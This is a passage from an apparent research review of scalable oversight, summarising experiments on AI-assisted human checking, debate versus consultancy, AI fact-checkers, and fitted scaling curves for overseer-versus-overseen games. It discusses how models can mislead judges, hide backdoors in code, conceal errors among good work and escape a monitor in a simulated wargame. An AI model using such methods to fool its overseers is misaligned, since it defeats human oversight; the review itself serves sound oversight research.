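Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments on questions that few participants could answer from memory. For the preliminary experiment, they recruited 192 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants first gave their own answers, which were right 55% of the time, and then questioned the model as they liked. Before questioning it, half of them read two arguments it had written, one for each answer.

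The model alone scored 75%. People who talked to it without seeing the arguments scored 69%, which was significantly worse. Those who saw both arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from either score.

Each of the experiment's 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that participants reached the right answer in 72 of these cases, or 38%. In 20 of the 72, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation, despite having given the wrong one earlier. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. So participants caught about a fifth of the 192 errors by what could reasonably be called checking. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably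 fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

Participants who saw both arguments did better than the others when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so the finding is exploratory. These participants' probability estimates scored worse overall, probably because they put less trust in a model that was right three times out of four. A score that combines cases where the model is right with cases where it is wrong can therefore penalise the scepticism that an overseer needs.

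The main experiment gave people more time and a way to check claims independently. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions on surgery, Lojban and the same two areas of law, over several weeks. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The answers were correct 75% of the time. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without using other AI systems. Half of them also received a list of six points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer.

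People with this guidance scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. In the first wave of 67 people, the group with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave of 39, who received $15 for each correct answer and could stop once they were satisfied, the two groups did about equally well.

People with guidance moved towards GPT-4's answer less than people without it when the model was right, but by the same amount when it was wrong. Poor advice was part of the problem. Experts who reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

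Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI output, and they also averaged 73%, so GPT-4's answers had made no clear difference to the average. Individual scores varied much more without the answers, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing the answers seems to have pulled both good and bad researchers towards the model's own score of 75%.

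### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Many participants wrote that they trusted the model more because they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant, working on a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

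Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, so greater confidence may be reasonable in a single case. But average confidence across all the wrong answers should not rise. Suppose that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Someone who starts 75% sure that an answer is right should become 79% sure if she finds no contradiction and 50% sure if she finds one. Her average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 71%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they were misjudging what their research showed. They may have overestimated their chance of finding a mistake, or counted support for some of the model's claims as support for its conclusion.

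This is a serious problem for oversight because giving people more time is an obvious way to make their checks more reliable. In this experiment, research helped on average because most of the model's answers were right, but it also made people more confident in the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues expect a similar bias whenever overseers can guess what a generally reliable system would say, even if they haven't seen its answer.

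The researchers said their null results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They tested only two simple methods, on two-choice questions, and did not test stronger ones such as debate over several turns. Their participants were lay people whose motivation may have varied, and the guidance was often poor. The bias might be weaker with expert judges or easier checks. However, the researchers said they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

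### Critiques, evidence and verdicts

A model can also help overseers by pointing out flaws in an output. William Saunders and colleagues studied this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which Bowman and colleagues cite as earlier evidence that language models can help people with difficult tasks relevant to oversight. CriticGPT, a critique-writing model that OpenAI described in 2024, had more mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone.

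Critiques may also make overseers think more alike. In a feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A study of four people and one paper is very weak evidence, but the result resembles the narrow spread of scores among people who had seen GPT-4's answers. If all the overseers rely on the same critique, adding more overseers will catch fewer extra errors than if they judged independently.

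Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied which parts of an AI's output help people and which mislead them. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of repeated runs that agreed on the verdict. On 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a typical person and 80.6% for a majority vote of people.

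People still did better than the AI fact-checker on the sentences where it was least confident. On 280 of these, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Reversing the deferral strategy, so that people judged those sentences and the AI judged the rest, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then compared ten groups of raters on sentences of this kind, one working unaided and the others seeing different parts of the fact-checker's output. Raters who saw only search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right, against 71.3% for the unaided group. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than the unaided group (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than the unaided group when it was wrong.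 Showing two opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed accuracy. The combined system reached 91.3% when it used votes from people who had seen only the evidence.

This is the most encouraging result for assisted oversight in these studies, because the help improved people's judgments without leading them into the AI's errors. But when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer produced a significant improvement, and the full output with verdicts and confidence now made their judgments worse overall. A forecast based on a single session with new raters could therefore be wrong about the same people a few months later.

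The method also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. The reported accuracies imply that the fact-checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences that no human saw because the AI was confident about them. Even perfect human raters, therefore, could not have raised the combined system's accuracy above about 93.5%. If future systems are confident in more of their errors, people will have fewer chances to catch them.

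### A larger test on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people in July and August 2026. The tasks included spotting deceptive answers, unsafe plans and factual errors. The researchers chose tasks on which models still made many mistakes, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often current models fail in ordinary use.

They tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without indicating which it preferred. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided tasks. The changes are much larger when the results are split by whether the model's own answer was right. The table compares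 them with the evidence-only result from Google DeepMind.

| Study and type of help | People's accuracy when the model was right | People's accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: evidence only | 71% → 79% | 62% → 64% |
| Shi and colleagues: candidate answers | 76% → 84% | 37% → 21% |
| Shi and colleagues: divided tasks | 78% → 89% | 36% → 22% |

With either kind of help in the newer study, people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Their accuracy at recognising unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with divided tasks. On a set of deception questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. Dividing up the task often left people with little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already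 filled in 96% of the parts.

The records do not show that Shi and colleagues assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of these changes. The comparison also uses an answer the model gave separately, which may differ from the advice a particular person saw. But the drops are large, and they match what Jain and colleagues found when they showed people the AI's conclusions.

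Overall accuracy would hide this problem even more as models improve. Suppose Gemini erred on only 5% of the questions and dividing up the task had the same effects as in the table. People's overall accuracy would rise by about ten percentage points, because the help improves their answers on the 95% of questions that the model gets right. But they would correct only 22% of its errors, compared with 36% without help.

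The unaided committees correctly answered more than a third of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, type of help and confidence measure for choosing between the human and model answers, but found no reliable rule for when to trust the people over the model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better of the two sources alone.

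## Debate studies with human judges

People working with a single model often miss its errors, whereas in a debate an opponent has a reason to point them out. Six studies published between 2022 and 2026 tested whether debate helps human judges. The two earliest found no benefit and the other four found some. Much of this disagreement is because the studies compared debate with different alternatives.

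### The null results of 2022

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 freelance writers to argue for one of two answers to questions about short stories. The questions came from QuALITY, which Bowman and colleagues also used. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. When a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong. The judges were 194 crowd workers with 90 seconds per question. They saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts, or the story with both excerpts and arguments.

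Judges' accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. It was 72–74% when judges also had the excerpts, and 68–72% when they had both the excerpts and the arguments. Well-chosen evidence therefore helped, but adding arguments about it did not improve accuracy further. Judges also responded to features that have little to do with truth, such as length. Every ten extra words in an argument raised its chance of being chosen by about 1.2 percentage points.

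These writers never answered each other, so for the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired ten writers to rebut the original arguments. They kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges, gave them five minutes with each story and let them abstain. Judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% with excerpts alone, and right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% with arguments and rebuttals. When the scoring favored abstaining below 75% certainty, the share of wrong answers was about 13% with or without arguments. None of the differences was significant.

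### Hiding the source from the judge

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges saw only what the debaters wrote, plus short quotations that the software marked as genuine. They could ask questions and chose when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. They nearly always began by giving each answer a probability close to 50%.

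Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that accuracy could reach at most about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. On average, the debates revealed only 3.5% of a story. The comparison between debate and consultancy is not perfectly controlled, since the team introduced consultancy four months into the data collection and the mix of participants changed over time.

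When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, not a significant difference. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges as a consultant: they were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when human consultants did. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the text, but used language models as debaters. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, 2026), Khan's human judges benefited substantially, and optimising the debaters to be more persuasive improved judges' accuracy.

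### Judges with opinions of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had firm views, unlike an unfamiliar story, where judges have no stake in the answer. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical. The judges assessed 121 claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o either argued both sides or acted as a consultant with an assigned position. In both protocols it worked from reference sources that it could cite. Each protocol had 448 sessions of three rounds, in which judges could ask questions.

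Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after, because opposite effects in the two groups nearly cancelled. Accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0% among mainstream judges and rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptical judges. With these figures, consultancy would have appeared to improve accuracy in a sample with less than about 40% mainstream judges.

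Judges were also better calibrated after debate, though still not well calibrated. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. On the usual definition, a judge with the same accuracy who always claimed 70% confidence would have scored 0.21. Anyone using judges' confidence to set a threshold for accepting outputs would have to recalibrate it first.

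### Starting from a wrong belief

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who start out mistaken. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides in three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, they analysed 507 judgments from people recruited online and told not to look anything up.

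Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built aircraft that fly reliably at supersonic speed or that they have not. The researchers called those who chose correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and aimed for similar numbers of each, randomly dropping responses from the larger group if needed. Participants then answered a more specific question, read a debate on it and answered again. In one debate, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. The opposing debater replied that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist.

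Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In a separate group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, which was not a significant change, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. Confidence had risen similarly when Recchia's participants researched a model's answers.

The debate judges started below 50% accuracy, so even switching answers at random would have improved their score. Of the 54 debate judges who began with the wrong answer, 19 changed to the right one (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer changed to the wrong one (11%). If both groups had switched at the same rate, accuracy would have risen by about four points instead of sixteen. In consultancy, 41% of judges who began wrong and 44% of those who began right switched, which gives no sign that consultancy moved judges toward the right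 answer.

After reading a debate about a documented fact, judges were still wrong 42% of the time. Erroneous judges' accuracy improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still worse than guessing. The final gap between debate (92 judges) and consultancy (80 judges) was nine points, which chance could easily produce.

Combining judges gave the best result. The researchers formed 72 groups of three after the fact from people who had read the same debate in different experiments. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% after. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a gain of only two groups after the debates.

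Pooling independent judgments could account for most of the advantage of voting. Across the experiments that supplied these judges, individuals were right about 58.6% of the time after a debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 62.8% of the time. Group chat did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but confidence rose by five points.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of reading a debate transfers to other questions on the same topic. Transfer would be valuable for oversight because nobody can hold a debate about every output. In this condition, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, and the paper treats the similarity to 57.6% as a sign that the benefit carried over. This is weak evidence because the score was not significantly better than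 guessing, and the true values could differ by more than ten points in either direction.

The same debates affected AI judges differently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other proprietary models showed no significant change. Carro and colleagues suggest that these models already knew most of the facts, so they could learn little from a debate but could still be misled by it. Debate may therefore have opposite effects on model judges and on people reading the same transcripts.

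### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Judges | Debaters | Judges' access to the source | Comparison | Comparison score | Debate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single arguments | 194 crowd workers | Freelance writers | Full story, 90 seconds | Same excerpts, no arguments | 72–74% | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | 16 freelancers | Freelance writers | Full story, 5 minutes | Same excerpts, no arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
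| Michael and colleagues | University debaters and researchers | The same people | Quotations only | Assigned consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | The same people | GPT-4 | Quotations only | Assigned consultancy | 80% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people chosen for their views | GPT-4o | Sources cited by the model | Assigned consultancy | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 people recruited online | Claude Opus 4.5 | No source text | Judges' own first answers | 41.3% | 57.6% |

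Debaters have more to contribute when they can see information that the judges can't. Judges in the 2022 study could search the story themselves, and the excerpts alone had already brought their accuracy to about 73%. Michael's judges knew nothing about the story at the start, so every genuine quotation gave them new information. However, no judges in that study saw the quotations without the arguments, so it cannot show how much of the rise in accuracy from 50% to 84% came from the arguments. The 2022 study did include an excerpts-only condition, and adding arguments did not improve accuracy.

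Judges did ten points worse with consultants than with debaters, even though consultants quoted slightly more new text per round. The amount of evidence therefore does not explain the difference, but the choice of evidence might. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a lying consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. This works because both sides accept the story as authoritative, and debaters arguing about a claim beyond human knowledge may have no such text.

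The measured benefit of debate also depends on the consultancy baseline. Assigned consultancy does worse when the consultant is better at lying, regardless of how debate performs. Replacing GPT-4 with people turned a two-point deficit for debate into a ten-point advantage, and half of that change came from consultancy getting worse. A future study could therefore report a larger benefit from debate simply because its model lies more convincingly.

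Judges' starting beliefs matter because a persuasive consultant makes initially correct judges less accurate and initially mistaken ones more accurate. In Carro's study, judges who started with correct beliefs gained 8.5 points from debate and those who started with mistaken beliefs gained 24.4, although neither gain was significant on its own. A sample of mostly well-informed people would probably have shown a much smaller benefit from the same transcripts.

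### Debate against trusting the model

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that users outside experiments typically review a single model's answer. Michael, Rahman and Carro all assigned their consultants an answer to defend, so none of them compared debate with consulting a model that chooses its own answer.

Their data allow a rough estimate. Rahman and colleagues report consultancy results separately for right and wrong positions. Combining their subgroups, judges reached the right verdict in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If a model that chooses its own side is right with probability $q$, and judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy is

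$$0.84\,q + 0.37\,(1-q)$$

This equals debate's 70.1% when $q$ is about 0.70. When $q is higher, consulting the model gives better overall accuracy than debate, and accepting everything it says gives better accuracy still. The same calculation for Michael's human experts gives a break-even point of about 86%. An honest expert who had read the story should be right about 92.5% of the time, which is the ceiling, so believing such an expert would have been more accurate than debate, which reached 84%.

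The case for debate rests on the errors that judges let through.

| Procedure | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human consultant (Michael and colleagues) | 40% | About 12% |
| Human debate (Michael and colleagues) | 16% | 16% |
| GPT-4o consultant (Rahman and colleagues) | 63% | 16% |
| GPT-4o debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 30% | 30% |

The 12% is based on the assumption that Michael's consultants were right in exactly half the sessions. In both studies, debate more than halved the false acceptance rate, but it also led judges to reject more right answers.

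Suppose a model produces 1,000 claims and 900 are right. At Rahman's rates, judges who consult the model would accept 755 right claims and 63 wrong ones, so 7.7% of the claims they accept would be wrong. With debate, they would accept 631 right claims and 30 wrong ones, or 4.5% wrong. If they accepted every claim, 10% would be wrong. Debate has the lowest overall accuracy of the three but also the smallest share of wrong claims among those accepted, so whether it beats trusting the model depends on how much worse it is to accept a false claim than to reject a true one. If the model is deliberately hiding its worst errors among good work, the false acceptance rate is the measure that matters.

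These figures could change if judges knew that a consultant was right 90% of the time, because they would presumably believe it more often and catch fewer of its errors. The calculation also assumes that a model's own mistakes are no harder to expose than the false claims researchers assigned to it.

### More persuasive debaters

Later models will argue better than GPT-4 did. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic study by Durmus and colleagues, which found that larger and more capable Claude models were more persuasive. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that language models persuade people well in one-to-one conversation, especially when they tailor their arguments to the listener.

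That is bad news for consultancy, but a debate has a persuader on each side. In a simplified model, the odds that the judge picks the true answer are

$$k \times \frac{h}{d}$$

where $h$ is the skill of the honest debater, $d$ the skill of the dishonest one and $k$ the advantage that truth gives when skills are equal. Michael's 84% corresponds to odds of 5.25 to 1. If both debaters become twice as persuasive, the ratio and the accuracy stay where they were. A consultant arguing for a falsehood has no opponent, so doubling its skill halves the judge's odds. Starting from the 60% accuracy against Michael's lying consultants, that would leave judges right only 43% of the time. Evidence that AI persuades people better than human experts do therefore counts against debate only if it also shows that $k$ shrinks or that the false side gains more.

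The few results available lean in debate's favour. Judges were right in 78% of debates between GPT-4 debaters and 84% of debates between skilled humans, though the difference was not significant, and Khan's results point the same way. Arguing for the correct answer also gave consultants some advantage when they had no opponent. In Rahman's study, consultants arguing for the correct answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started with the wrong one, while consultants arguing for a wrong answer persuaded 51% of those who had started with the right one. Michael and colleagues attribute 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts to an honest debater's failure to use important evidence, an error that more skill should reduce. They add that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that their participants may never have found the best dishonest strategies.

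Matching debaters for skill does not remove a judge's existing bias towards the false answer, as the mistaken judges in Carro's study suggest. On very hard questions, both sides' arguments may also become too complex for the judge to follow. The true answer would then lose its advantage, and accuracy would fall towards 50% however skilled the debaters were.

Two copies of one model may also be unequal on a particular question. *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, a 2025 paper by Carro and other colleagues, found the effect described in its title. This effect helps the honest side when the model knows the answer, but it helps the side arguing for the false answer when the model is mistaken, which is when people most need debate to work. Carro and colleagues did not report how often Opus 4.5 knew the right answer in the 2026 study. It probably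 knew most of the answers, since the questions concerned documented facts, so the 57.6% comes largely from debates in which the model's knowledge favoured the truth.

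## Model-only oversight experiments and the curves fitted to them

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most debate studies that use them collect only a few hundred judgments. Researchers often use a weaker language model as the judge instead. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 model judgments alongside their 507 human ones. Using models also lets researchers vary the capability gap between judge and debaters. They can give the same debates to judges ranging from a tiny model to one as strong as the debaters, and see how oversight changes as the judge gets weaker.

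Model judges may be poor substitutes for people, however, since debate helped Carro's human judges but mostly did not help the weaker models.

### An early large comparison

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared oversight methods on nine tasks, with 128 questions per task and about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 acted as debater or consultant, and four models judged, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. These models are now long out of date.

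Judges did better with debate than with assigned consultancy on every task. Debate had a smaller advantage over letting the judge answer alone. It helped every judge except the weakest when debaters could read an article that the judge could not, but helped little or not at all when everyone saw the same material. The studies with human judges showed a similar pattern.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the strong model argued for the answer it favoured, which was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. A lone consultant convinced judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones. Stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate.

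### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tested much newer models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). A strong model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, then agrees or disagrees with the solution and argues its case. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct, which is closer to real oversight than choosing between two answers. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, so its disadvantage is lower ability rather than missing information. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

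Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. For right answers, F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for wrong answers. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 41%, because it scores zero on the wrong answers.

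The table shows the gain from debate over open consultancy. "Checking" is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem instead of summarising the other models' claims.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Solve rate alone, debater / judge | Gain in macro-F1 | Checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
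| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points, not significant | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler judging prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more robust estimate. The gains therefore range from about 7 to 16 points on three pairings. The other two showed no detectable gain, though gains smaller than about three to five points could have gone undetected.

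Where debate helped, it lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, while the false rejection rate stayed roughly the same. Human judges in Michael's and Rahman's studies rejected more correct answers under debate, though those studies used assigned consultancy as the baseline.

The critic's effect varied by judge. When Elasky and colleagues added only the critic's opening to the bare answer, the share of wrong solutions that the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted fell by 35.0 percentage points. Opus 4.5, which had been rejecting too many right solutions, became more lenient. Its acceptance rate rose by 33.3 points for right solutions and by 8.5 points for wrong ones.

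### Critic advantage as a predictor

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

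The critic's advantage over the judge is a promising leading indicator, but the evidence comes from only five pairings. If debate helps on three of the five, a measure unrelated to debate would rank those three highest by chance one time in ten. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis within their own experiments, not an established law. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the data cannot show whether failing just one would prevent a gain.

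The relation is also partly arithmetic. On the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic. If a judge matches the critic's score, its gain over judging the answer alone must be close to the critic's advantage.

Elasky and colleagues also ran a test that provides better evidence because it directly changed the gap between judge and debaters. They kept the first pairing's transcripts and replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with one as large as the debaters. Macro-F1 rose from 69.2% to 80.5% under consultancy but only from 83.3% to 83.7% under debate. Debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, as expected if a stronger judge has less to learn from the critic. The simpler prompt had a similar effect, raising consultancy to 77.4% and debate only to 84.7%. A reported gain from debate can therefore depend heavily on how well the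 researchers prompted the judge in the baseline.

As AI systems improve, one of the two conditions may become easier to meet and the other harder, because a more capable critic has a larger advantage over a human judge but may make claims that are harder to check. The logic puzzles show that a judge can sometimes check claims despite a large gap in ability. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of them, yet it nearly always worked through the critic's claims. Solving these puzzles means finding a rule that turns one grid into another, and anyone can test a proposed rule against the examples. Research plans and long arguments can rarely be tested this way.

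Measuring the critic's advantage also requires knowing the correct answers, so a forecaster would have to assume that the advantage on solvable problems also holds on unsolvable ones. No model was trained to win, so the results don't show what happens when a critic has learned to mislead the judge.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts on the successful pairings, and Kenton's earlier study also found no significant effect from extra rounds. Replacing the critic with a second consultant who defended its own separate answer did not help. Elasky and colleagues tried this on two code pairings. The score rose by 2.1 points on one, which was not significant, and fell by a significant 5.6 points on the other.

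### When strong models disagree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests weak judges on 620 expert-level questions that two strong models had answered differently, one of them correctly. Yuyang Jiang and colleagues compare debate with double consultancy, in which each model argues separately, and with their own method, in which the models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers.

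| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Always believing the better expert | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two experts at random. On the hardest questions, from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, judges scored only 33% to 44% after debates. These debaters had to defend assigned positions, whereas Elasky's critic could agree with the proposer, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Elasky and colleagues note that their predictor does not transfer cleanly to debates with assigned positions.

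The collaborative method scored higher mainly because the experts settled the question themselves. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The judge therefore caught almost none of the cases in which the experts agreed on a wrong answer.

The collaborative method's advantage over debate also depended on how strong the judge was. For one pair of experts, the method was 6.3 points ahead of debate with the weakest judges but 3.7 and 2.8 points behind with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can follow a complicated debate well enough to learn from it.

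### Ratings for overseers and overseen systems

A few pairings cannot show how oversight changes over a wide range of capability gaps. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) fitted curves to results from up to 14 models and used them to estimate oversight success at larger gaps. This is the most explicit extrapolation among the studies discussed here.

They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a system trying to defeat it, called Houdini. There are four games:

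- **Mafia**, a party game in which a group tries to identify a hidden opponent;
- **Debate**, in which the judge is the Guard;
- **Backdoor Code**, in which one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it;
- **Wargames**, a simulated story in which an AI tries to escape from its monitor.

The researchers played each model in one role against each model in the other and turned the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Every model gets one rating as an overseer and another as the overseen system, because it may be better at one role. If $E_G$ is the overseer's rating and $E_H$ the overseen system's, the overseer wins with probability

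$$p(E_G,E_H)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, about 91% when it is 400 points ahead, and about 9% when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues then relate these game ratings to general ability, $g$. They measure general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. The curve has three straight pieces:

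$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play the game properly, and small improvements make no difference. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points to the game rating. Above $g_2$, the model plays as well as the game allows. All three parts of the curve appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. For the four oversight games, the researchers used a statistical criterion to decide whether the data justified including the flat parts. In their estimates for large gaps, they assumed that ratings never level off.

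| Game | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Overseen system's rating as ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

In three of the games, greater ability helped overseers more than it helped the systems they oversaw. The estimates for two of those games are still below 14%, because an overseer that starts far behind can lose even if it improves faster.

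### Chains of overseers

The estimates in the table assume that overseers work in a chain. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which, if the check succeeds, becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. With $n$ steps, each step covers an equal share of the gap in general ability, and every step must succeed:

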